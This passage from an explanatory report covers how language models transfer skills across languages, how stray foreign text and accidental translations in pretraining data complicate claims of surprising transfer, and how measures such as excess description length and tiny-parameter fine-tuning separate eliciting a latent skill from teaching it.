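The results Haj Ahmed and colleagues got from training models in Arabic fit this explanation. Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese are related to Arabic, while Japanese, Korean and French aren't. After accounting for starting scores, the related languages gained about 8 points *less* than the others, and having a similar script made no clear difference. The models seem to have learned how to answer this kind of test, which doesn't depend on knowing a related language. However, the instructions for each test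 question were always in Arabic, so some of the gain may have come from the models getting better at following Arabic instructions.

The scoring offers another explanation. If PaLM 2 writes poor Swahili, so does the reference model tuned on Swahili, and a score of 50 in Swahili may stand for much worse answers than a score of 50 in English. The scores therefore leave out the effect of a small pretraining share in the *target* language. The correlation of 0.22 concerns the tuning language, so it shows that a language with little pretraining text can still supply useful examples, but not that a few examples can bring out good answers in a language the model was barely trained on. Native speakers rated the reference models' answers highly in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, but the researchers didn't check this for Swahili or Estonian.

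Experiments that measure plain accuracy suggest that the scoring hid how much the test language matters. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 215 or 300 multiple-choice questions in one language, then tested them on the same kind of question in ten others. The test language accounted for about 75% of the variation in the gains. The language of the examples accounted for only 9%, which agrees with Shaham and colleagues' finding that it matters little. Accuracy in Hindi and Bengali rose by 0.7 points on average, about half as much as in the Romance languages.

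The gains were small everywhere, probably because these models could already follow instructions. In the other languages, the gains averaged 1.25 points, about 62% of the gain from training directly on the target language. Training on a different test in a different language added 0.78 points, so more than half of the 1.25-point gain may have come from general practice with multiple-choice questions.

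### Hundreds of examples in the target language

The classic study of how gains grow with the number of examples is Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*. They fine-tuned two encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, on a full English training set and then on a small number of examples in the target language. These are the average scores of multilingual BERT across the target languages:

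| Task | No target-language examples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the grammar of sentences | 53.0 | 66.7 | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 67.2 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| Finding names | 79.3 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| Natural language inference | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |

Ten sentences added about 13 points on the two grammatical tasks, while a thousand sentence pairs added only 2 points on inference. Scores for answering questions about a passage also rose slowly, from 45.6 to 50.2 after ten articles with roughly 250 questions. XLM-R showed the same pattern. The languages that had done worst without examples generally gained most. Grammatical analysis improved by almost 40 points in Korean, but much less in Swedish, where it was already good.

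The example counts aren't quite comparable, because a sentence in a grammatical task has a label for every word and an inference pair has only one. But a control experiment shows that this isn't the only reason the tasks differ. Lauscher and colleagues skipped the English training and used only the target-language examples. On inference, multilingual BERT scored 34.0% after 100 examples, about the same as guessing, and 40.2% after 1,000. So nearly all of the model's skill at inference had come from the English training, and had transferred before the model saw any target-language examples. On parts of speech, the model scored 87.1% after 100 sentences, with or without English training.

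So the examples produced large gains in grammar partly by bringing out a latent skill, but that skill owed little to cross-lingual transfer from English. For these tasks, the researchers left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a small component that read its representations. A hundred Korean sentences can't have taught that component all of Korean grammar, so the pretrained model must already have represented much of the difference between Korean nouns and verbs, which it had presumably learned from Korean text.

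On natural language inference, Lauscher and colleagues found nothing close to the hypothetical jump from 52% to 82% after thirty Amharic demonstrations. Their models were small encoders, and a model that has never learned a test's answer format has more to gain from a few examples. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a large jump is typical.

Unlike Shaham and colleagues, they found that similarity between languages and the amount of pretraining text mattered a lot when the model had not yet been trained on any target-language examples of the task. For multilingual BERT, grammatical similarity to English correlated at 0.92 with scores for analysing sentences. The size of the target language's Wikipedia correlated at 0.77 with scores for inference and 0.89 with scores for answering questions. These scores measure accuracy in the target language directly, so they also reflect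 any weakness the model has in the language itself.

### Training a model to reason in English

The 1,000 examples used to fine-tune s1 were all in English, so any gain in another language is zero-shot transfer. Yong and colleagues used MGSM to compare s1 with the original Qwen model and other models of similar size. The scores for s1 differ slightly from those given earlier because the prompts were different.

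| Language | Qwen 2.5, 14B | s1: the same model after 1,000 English examples | R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Chinese | 84.0% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| French | 67.6% | 85.2% | 74.4% | 64.8% |
| Bengali | 74.0% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Telugu | 50.8% | 59.6% | 22.4% | 73.2% |
| Swahili | 40.4% | 55.6% | 22.4% | 71.2% |

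The training added 10.8 points in English and an average of 10 points across the ten other languages, so almost all of the gain carried over. The Swahili score rose 15 points, although the training examples contained no Swahili. The model must have applied its new habit of long reasoning to Swahili questions it could already understand.

But the gaps between languages hardly changed. After the training, Swahili's gap with English shrank from 42 to 37 points, while Telugu's grew from 31 to 33. Questions in these two languages aren't inherently too hard for a model of this size. Gemma 3 scored well above s1 in both, probably because its training covered them better, even though it scored below s1 in the other four languages. The s1 model lacked knowledge of Swahili and Telugu, which more English reasoning wouldn't supply.

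Much more training in other languages can even do harm. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen by training another version of Qwen 2.5 on 800,000 examples in English and Chinese. The model scored only 22.4% in both Swahili and Telugu, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 14.4% in Telugu. Yong and colleagues think the long training made these models forget languages they had known. A low score after heavy fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence about what the original model could do.

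The benefit of longer reasoning also depended on model size. Raising the limit on s1's reasoning from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 9.4 points in languages other than English for the 14-billion-parameter model, but only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Earlier researchers had tested only a model of the smaller size and concluded that longer reasoning might not help much in other languages.

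Skills transferred less well to other subjects than to other languages. On academic questions in several languages, longer reasoning added 11.5 points in science and mathematics and 3.2 in business. In medicine, the score rose from 73.0% to 73.8% and then fell to 71.0% as the limit on reasoning length increased. On medical questions in English and French, s1 did up to about 10% worse than the original Qwen model. Longer reasoning also lowered scores on English questions about food customs in different countries. Since these failures also occurred in English, a change of language does not explain them. They fit the earlier finding that reasoning transfers better than facts.

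Newer models still do worse in languages with little training text. For *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate the same problems in 14 languages for 94 kinds of task, such as number sequences and logic puzzles. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got 28.4% right in English and 9.9% in Swahili. The 14-billion-parameter model got 54.2% and 40.9%, so its Swahili score was about three quarters of its English score instead of about one third. Native speakers didn't check the Swahili, Telugu and Bengali versions, which may account for some of the gap. Dobler and colleagues also didn't test whether training in one language helped in another.

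### Where small doses work and where they do not

The number of examples is a poor guide to the size of the gain. The experiments used different models and scores, so only large differences between the rows mean much:

| Skill and model | Help | Average change in the languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, GPT-OSS-120B (Haj Ahmed and colleagues) | No examples, but room to reason | +41.0 points |
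| Reading questions, GPT-OSS-120B (Haj Ahmed and colleagues) | 4,800 examples in Arabic | +33.5 points |
| School mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B (Yong and colleagues) | 8 worked solutions in the prompt, in the target language | +3.0 points |
| School mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B (Yong and colleagues) | 1,000 English examples with long reasoning | +10.0 points |
| Following instructions, PaLM 2 (Shaham and colleagues) | 40 examples across 11 languages | Clear gain |
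| Multiple-choice tests, nine small models (Dymkiewicz and colleagues) | 215 or 300 examples in another language | +1.25 points |
| Parts of speech, multilingual BERT (Lauscher and colleagues) | 10 sentences in the target language | +13.0 points |
| Inference, multilingual BERT (Lauscher and colleagues) | 1,000 pairs in the target language | +2.2 points |

A few examples worked best when the model could already understand the text and only had to learn what to do with it, such as respond to a request, name a part of speech or pick an option. Many models can now do this in most languages, so a few examples add little. A few examples also do little to supply facts the model lacks.

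Examples helped least when the model didn't understand the language well enough. Eight worked solutions in Swahili raised Qwen's score from 40.4% to 46.8%, and 1,000 in English raised it to 55.6%, still far below its English score. Neither Yong and colleagues nor Haj Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hundreds of reasoning examples in Swahili or Amharic, so a moderate number in those languages might help more.

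In such a language, an evaluator can learn more by translating the test into English than by adding examples. s1 solved 84% of the same problems when it read them in English and reasoned in Swahili, so most of its failures on the Swahili version were failures to understand the question.

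## Did the skill transfer, or had the model already read text in the language?

Even in zero-shot transfer, a model's pretraining data may include millions of words of ordinary text in the target language. The most common mistake in claims of surprising transfer is to overlook this text, which is easy to do because nobody can read a whole pretraining dataset and many developers don't publish theirs.

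### Foreign text in English models

Several teams had reported that models pretrained only on English did surprisingly well in other languages. To check whether the training text had included those languages, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six collections of text used to pretrain English models. All six contained other languages, in amounts from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens. One collection, C4, contained text in other languages even though its makers had used a classifier to remove it.

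Foreign text made up only 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and 0.22% for T5, a Google model. No single foreign language exceeded 0.15% of either dataset. These figures are estimates. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines flagged as foreign in each collection. Most were foreign, but in a collection of stories, 55 of the 200 were English.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested the models on labelling parts of speech in dozens of languages. RoBERTa did better in languages that had more text in its training data, with a correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger one. Performance correlated less strongly with a language's grammatical similarity to English, at about 0.3. The amount of text mattered less for BERT and T5, which the researchers attribute to those models' tokenizers. These replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder,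 which made some scripts unreadable.

The correlation doesn't prove that the stray text caused the transfer. Languages that are common on the web leak into English collections more often, and they are probably also more likely to use Latin letters and share words with English. Retraining the models on purely English text would settle the question, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone could filter a large collection well enough.

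### Accidental translations in PaLM

For translation, documents that contain two languages may matter more than the total amount of text. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM could translate although its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched its 780 billion tokens of training text for translations included by accident (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023). They looked for documents that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then compared the sentences' representations to find pairs with the same meaning.

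About 1.4% of the documents (or fragments of long documents) in PaLM's training data were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. The data included more than 30 million translated pairs, with some in every language studied, from 5,333 for Gujarati to 6.6 million for French. A conventional translation system trained on the French pairs did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

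To measure the effect of these translations, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on a similar mixture of text, then trained them again with other bilingual text in place of the translations, which had made up only 0.5% of the training examples. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. Without the translations, the 1-billion-parameter model's score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. When the researchers removed all the foreign text they could detect, the larger model still scored 17.3, though it could translate only from languages in Latin script. Some foreign text had probably gone undetected, and the languages' similarities to English may also have helped.

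Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a cleaner version of this experiment. They pretrained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. When they removed the bilingual documents, about 2% of the total, the average BLEU score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with translations, roughly a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2, while restoring documents that mixed languages without translating raised it to 12.4.

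Other skills hardly depended on these documents. Scores on inference and reasoning tasks changed by at most 4%, and scores for answering questions across two languages fell by about 10%. This supports the view that reasoning can transfer without translations to connect the languages, at least between English and three languages that share its alphabet. Every test prompt included five examples, but these did not make up for the missing translations.

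### The Bengali claim

CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), a *60 Minutes* episode, contains a well-known claim of surprising transfer. The narrator said that a Google program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in the language, it could translate "all of Bengali".

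BuzzFeed News reported that the program was PaLM. Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google had trained PaLM on Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, the company's paper put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. Another Google paper, *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), gives 0.006%. It is unclear why the figures differ, but out of 780 billion tokens they come to about 200 million and 47 million, so PaLM had read a lot of Bengali by either count.

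A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied this. The spokesperson said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but Google had not trained it to translate or to answer questions. That claim is more defensible than the narrator's. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in 2022 that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Briakou and colleagues found 43,046 such pairs. Some may be false matches, since the researchers checked the pairs' quality only for French, but it is very unlikely that all of them are.

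Manyika was right that a little prompting made a big difference. Briakou and colleagues measured PaLM's translations from English into Bengali with chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's short letter sequences match those in a human translation. With a standard prompt that named the two languages in English, PaLM scored 27.8, and about a third of its output wasn't in Bengali. When the prompt gave each language's name in that language, the score rose to 43.5. Five example translations raised it to 47.2. Changing the language names in a prompt can't teach a model Bengali, so the better prompt must have brought out knowledge from pretraining. But these scores don't support the phrase "all of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what the phrase meant and how anyone had tested the claim.

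PaLM's results in mathematics are better evidence of transfer. It solved 46.0% of school problems when both the questions and its reasoning were in Bengali, and 46.4% in French, although its training data contained more than a hundred times as much French as Bengali. When PaLM reasoned in English about Bengali questions, it got 34.4% right with English worked examples in the prompt and 46.4% with Bengali ones. With one example each in English and five other widely used languages, none of them Bengali, it got 48.4%, so the examples didn't work by teaching it Bengali. PaLM had probably learned most of its mathematics from other languages, but it learned to read the questions from Bengali text.

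### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

To test what a model can do with a language it hasn't read, researchers need one that is nearly absent from the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, which linguists had only recently documented. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language from a grammar book.

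But a grammar book contains translated examples as well as explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could take in the entire book at once. They used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words:

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
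|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Only a word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples took up less than a fifth of the book and accounted for most of the improvement. None of the scores is high. On a different test, Gemini scored 65.2 translating Nepali into English with no help.

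The explanations also raised the score when used alone, but they contain Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well, and they conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond this vocabulary. Their analysis covers only a few prompts, so it could have missed a modest benefit from grammar. They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the example sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

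Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, found that explanations can help. They made new languages by enciphering French and Latin, so that *cheval* (horse) became *jeugzorc* and its irregular plural *chevaux* became *jeugzorvàt*. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the dictionary entries it needed and required exact translations of English phrases. When allowed to reason, it formed 15% of noun plurals correctly if it also had the grammar book's translated examples, and 66% if it had the relevant section of the book, including the explanations. With dictionary entries alone, it got none right. On the more complicated sentences, it scored zero or close to zero even with the explanations.

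The two results are compatible. In the Kalamang test, a model could get most of its score by finding the right words. Marmonier and colleagues supplied the words and gave almost no credit for wrong endings, so their test was much more sensitive to grammar. However, their languages were only partly new. The cipher hid French vocabulary, but many of the languages kept French patterns of agreement and word order, which the model knew from ordinary French.

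None of these scores is evidence that Gemini had latent knowledge of Kalamang. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a prompt that contains a dictionary supplies the skill, and Gemini could do very little without the materials. However, it already knew English and had a general ability to find and copy relevant examples.

### Invented languages

A model might also understand a language it has never read because the words look like those of languages it knows. Invented languages help separate the effect of this resemblance from the effect of having read the language, because only some of them borrow their words. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects translated sentences in 21 invented languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. An English speaker can partly read the Interlingua sentence that begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", but gets no help from familiar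 words in Kotava, whose creator made up its vocabulary from scratch.

The ten open models tested were much better with borrowed vocabularies. When translating into English, they averaged 35.2 chrF++ for languages with borrowed words and 14.5 for those with made-up words.

Exposure to the language also played a part. For OLMo 2, a model whose pretraining text is public, Jeong and colleagues counted how often short sequences from each language appeared in that text. Among languages with borrowed words, translation was better for those whose sequences appeared more often, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two translation directions. They found no such relationship among languages with made-up words, but there were only five of these, too few to show much.

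They then fine-tuned one of the open models, Qwen3.5-9B, separately on eight of the languages. These are its scores for translating from English before training and after about a million training tokens:

| Language | Source of its words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingua | Borrowed | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Esperanto | Borrowed | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Ido | Borrowed | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| Lingua Franca Nova | Borrowed | 30.3 | 64.2 |
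| Toki Pona | Borrowed | 13.3 | 59.6 |
| Lojban | Borrowed | 9.0 | 43.5 |
| Quenya | Made up | 8.6 | 68.3 |
| Klingon | Made up | 7.9 | 56.5 |

Jeong and colleagues report that learning curves for languages with borrowed words started higher and rose smoothly. The curves for Quenya and Klingon stayed low for the first 16,000 training tokens, perhaps a thousand short sentences, and then rose steeply. A few dozen examples would therefore do little to teach a model a language whose words it can't connect to any it has already learned.

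Only two of the eight languages have made-up words, and borrowed words did not always go with a high starting score. Lojban and Toki Pona borrowed theirs but started almost as low as Klingon, whose words are made up. Lojban's words no longer look like their sources, so visible resemblance probably matters more than origin. The final scores are also hard to compare across languages. Quenya ended 14 points above Esperanto, but the test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, and some collections may be easier or more repetitive than others.

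### What a claim of transfer must rule out

If researchers claim that a model learned a language from a few examples, they must show that its training data contained almost no text in that language. They should also check the data for closely related languages. A model trained on Spanish and Italian but no Interlingua could still understand much Interlingua, which would be transfer but not learning a language from scratch.

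Before claiming that a model learned to translate without seeing translations, researchers need to search its training data for documents containing both languages. Such claims are becoming harder to make because developers now deliberately add translated documents to pretraining data, as *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes.

Mathematical reasoning could have transferred to Bengali even though the model had read Bengali text, since it needed some to understand the questions. But it might instead have learned the mathematics itself from Bengali text, such as worked problems on a school website. Researchers could test this by removing such pages and retraining, as Oji and colleagues did with Persian sentences about particular facts. The PaLM results alone can't rule out this explanation, though a few such pages would hardly explain why PaLM did as well in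 Bengali as in French.

The test itself may also have been in the training data. *From LLM to NMT* (Enis and Hopkins, 2024) found evidence that Claude 3 Opus had seen a standard translation test, and built new ones to check its ability. The Kalamang test could lose its value in the same way now that Kalamang materials are online. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the test, omits example questions to avoid leaking them.

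Retraining is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for a commercial model whose training data are secret. They can write new questions to rule out memorized answers, or encipher text to rule out familiar words. But they can't use either method to find out how much Bengali or Swahili was in the model's training data.

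## How can one tell whether training revealed a skill or taught it?

Suppose two models answer a set of yes-or-no questions in Amharic with 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, both reach 90%. One model already knew how to answer such questions and only needed a cue, while the other learned how from the examples. Since their scores match both before and after training, the scores can't show which model already had the skill.

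The models may still have improved at different speeds. One or two examples should be enough for a model that only needs a cue, whereas a model that lacks the skill should improve gradually. Donoway and colleagues quantified this difference with excess description length (EDL), which measures, in bits, how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data.

### Loss as a number of bits

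A language model gives every possible answer to a question a probability. Its loss on the question depends on *p*, the probability it gave to the correct answer:

loss in bits = −log₂ *p*

The loss is 2 bits when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 25%, 1 bit at 50%, 0.2 bits at 87%, and zero at 100%.

The loss also measures the length of the message needed to send the answer, so a model that predicts answers well can be used to compress them. To tell a friend which of four equally likely answers is correct, you need two binary digits: 00, 01, 10 or 11. If you both have a model that usually predicts the answer, you can agree on a code with short messages for answers the model rates as likely and longer ones for the rest. With an average loss of 0.2 bits, you can encode 100 answers together in about 20 digits.

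### Encoding each label before training on it

Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice also has a set of training questions with their correct answers, or labels, while Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. She could send him billions of weights, but it's cheaper to send the labels:

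1. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current probabilities and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob decodes the label, and both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way.
3. Alice encodes the next label using the updated model, and they continue until Bob has every label.

Alice has to encode each label before training the model on it. Otherwise the model could memorize the labels, and the messages would shrink to almost nothing even if the model had learned nothing that applied to other questions.

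Once Bob has all the labels, he and Alice can train on them again as often as they like without sending anything more. They then test the final model on new questions. The formula for EDL compares the two stages:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label *i* just before training on it, *n* is the number of labels, and *L* is the final model's average loss on new questions. The sum in brackets is the total length of Alice's messages. The last term is the number of bits the final model would need to encode *n* new labels. The difference is the part of the messages that the model has turned into better predictions.

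Say there are 100 labels, and the loss starts at 2 bits and ends at 0.2. The EDL depends on when the loss falls:

| When the loss falls | Bits to send the 100 labels | Bits the final model needs for 100 new ones | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the first label | 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 | 20 | 1.8 bits |
| Evenly, from the first label to the last | 100 × 1.1 = 110 | 20 | 90 bits |
| Only on later passes through the same labels | 100 × 2 = 200 | 20 | 180 bits |

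The improvement is the same in all three cases, but the model absorbed fifty times as much information in the second as in the first.

A low EDL is a sign that a skill was latent only if the model also improved a lot during training. EDL is also zero if the model already showed the skill and its loss stays at 0.2 bits, or if training failed and the loss stays at 2 bits.

### What counts as information

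Donoway and colleagues show how EDL behaves in several simplified cases. In one, the labels are random. If there are four possible answers, each label takes 2 bits to encode however long the training lasts, so 100 labels take 200 bits. The model may memorize all of them, but it will still need 200 bits for 100 new ones, so the EDL is zero. Researchers can therefore check their measurement by shuffling the labels in their training data and repeating it. If the EDL isn't close to zero, something is wrong. EDL can also be negative when a model trains for so long that its predictions on new questions get worse.

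A second case is the learner that has 1,024 equally likely rules and sees one example that eliminates all but one. If only one rule predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding that label takes ten bits. If half of the rules predict "yes", encoding the label takes one bit and the label eliminates only the other half. Donoway and colleagues state that a yes-or-no label can add at most one bit to EDL, but by their formula this is true only on average. So the 30-bit limit for the thirty Amharic answers holds on average if the model's probabilities are sensible, but an overconfident model could exceed it through its mistakes.

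Rare inputs affect the average loss less than common ones. If a model learns a rule that lowers its loss by Δ bits per question, but the rule applies to only a fraction π of the questions, the average loss falls by πΔ. For example, if a test covers 100 languages equally, training that lowers the loss by one bit on every Amharic question would lower the average by only 0.01 bits, which a researcher could easily miss. A test for a skill in Amharic should therefore use only Amharic questions.

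### How the information grows with more examples

Some skills consist of many separate parts, and a model can't use a part until it has seen an example of it. Suppose there are *K* parts, each example shows one of them at random, and knowing a part lowers the loss on its questions by Δ bits. Donoway and colleagues derive the expected EDL after *n* examples:

EDL = Δ × [*K*(1 − e^(−*n*/*K*)) − *n*e^(−*n*/*K*)]

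The amount per example is more informative than the total. The table compares a skill with 50 parts, each worth 2 bits, with a latent skill that appears fully after one example and lowers the loss from 2 bits to 0.2:

| Number of examples | EDL per example, latent skill | EDL per example, 50 parts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 10 | 0.18 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 90 | 0.02 bits | 0.60 bits |
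| 500 | 0.004 bits | 0.20 bits |

For the latent skill, EDL per example falls from the start, because every example after the first is redundant. For the skill with 50 parts, it rises until the model has seen about five sixths of the parts and then falls. Donoway and colleagues propose these two patterns as signs of elicitation and teaching, respectively. At ten examples the two values happen to be equal, although the latent skill has fully appeared and the 50-part skill has barely begun to. A researcher therefore needs to measure EDL at several dataset sizes and also check how much the model improved.

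The format of the answers can obscure this pattern. If every training answer begins "The answer is", the model learns to write those words within a few examples, and its loss drops quickly even if it still gets the answers wrong. A skill the model is learning from scratch may then look latent at first. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the tokens of the answer itself. Researchers could also teach the format beforehand with an unrelated task.

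### Experiments that control what a model knows

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tests EDL on real models with tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, very little information, often a few bits from a single example, could bring out much of its maximum performance. Teaching a model to perform about as well took orders of magnitude more information.

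Donoway and colleagues summarize these companion experiments in their theory paper. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the amount of data grew, EDL per token fell steadily in the experiments where the researchers expected elicitation, and rose at first in those where they expected teaching. Shuffling the labels brought EDL per token close to zero.

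The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed what a model knew. They first taught it a skill such as multiplication in operator notation, then measured how much information it needed for the target task. This preparation lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. The other results might seem circular, since the researchers had to decide in advance which skills a model already had. Here they knew that the skill was present in one case and absent in the other. Multiplication is narrow and well defined, though, and it's less clear what the equivalent preparation would be for something like planning a research project.

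A similar effect occurs when models learn facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined how quickly models learned to match terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical abnormalities, with their identifiers. Some of these pairs were latent in the pretrained model, meaning that it had information about them but couldn't reliably produce them when it always chose its most likely answer. Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of fast learning. Sampling many answers to the same question would probably have revealed some of the latent pairs without training.

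The amount of information a dataset adds also depends on the model. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, and compressed each one as far as possible while keeping 90% of the improvement on new examples. The same data needed different numbers of bits in different models, and a dataset that needed more bits than another in one model could need fewer in a different model. So there is no single number of bits for teaching Amharic inference that can be compared with a measured EDL, and the comparison has to involve particular models.

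Their bit counts, which aren't EDL values, depend on the compression method and give only an upper limit on what the model needs. An adapter's effect is also hard to judge from its raw numbers. At about one bit per value, one compression method reproduced the adapter's numbers slightly more accurately than another but kept only 3% of the improvement, while the other kept 86%.

### Limiting the number of trainable parameters

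Another way to limit what a model can learn is to train only a few of its parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the researchers chose the parameters at random and measured how much of the possible improvement the training recovered:

recovery = (score after limited training − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a score of 60% recovers half of the gap. Recovering up to half of the gap took 10 to 100 parameters, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters used and the share of the gap recovered across different tasks, model families and model sizes.

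The reported figures are consistent with a curve of this form, where *N* is the number of trained parameters:

recovery = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.47(log₁₀*N* − 2)))

On this curve, 10 parameters recover 19% of the improvement, 100 recover 50%, 1,000 recover 81% and 10,000 recover 95%.

Such experiments support the idea of elicitation. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 letters of plain text. The model can't have learned more than that during training, however many examples it saw or how long they were. A complete account of how to solve a class of problems is unlikely to fit in 200 letters, so the model must already have had most of it.

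Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got an even smaller update to work in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and the algorithm made it more likely to write solutions like the ones that reached the right answer.

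| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 208 bits, enough to store the 26 letters of the alphabet at one byte each. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters gains only 7 of the 15 points available from an update of that size. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the training method, and a small gain from a small update doesn't show that the skill is absent. A large gain is much stronger evidence that the skill was already there. The model may also have had little to learn, since it already solved three quarters of the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may have changed only its style, for example by making its solutions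 longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems.

A small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning when it has to absorb too much information for its size. According to Donoway and colleagues, this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, but only above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. Elicitation can still take fewer parameters, because it has less information to absorb. If bringing out a skill takes 100 bits, about 1,000 parameters are enough at 0.1 bits each, whereas if teaching it takes a million bits, the adapter needs about a million parameters even at 1 bit each. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so teaching seems to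 use much of an adapter's capacity. Nobody has yet explained why adapters reach their limit at so many fewer bits per parameter in elicitation.

### Few examples can contain a lot of information

The number of examples is a poor measure of the information in them. Shaham and colleagues used 40 instruction-following examples, each with a full written answer. If we assume 200 tokens per answer and an average loss of 1.5 bits per token, the 40 answers contain 12,000 bits, far more than a thousand yes-or-no labels.

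Most of those bits have nothing to do with the skill. An answer about keeping a dog hydrated could recommend a fountain or a second bowl, and no amount of training would let a model predict which one the writer chose. EDL leaves out this unpredictable part. If training lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.4 bits per token, the EDL of the 8,000 tokens should be at most 8,000 × 0.1 = 800 bits. That is still far more than the 30 bits in thirty yes-or-no answers. So the small number of examples doesn't by itself rule out that they taught the model something, although the researchers' other results make that unlikely.

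Morris and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why reinforcement learning worked with so few parameters. A worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its exact wording, but supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a mark of right or wrong for each attempt. With four attempts per problem, the useful signal is at most 4 bits per problem on each pass through the data. The text of the attempts takes up far more than 4 bits, but without the marks it carries no information about the task.

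### How the measurements can mislead

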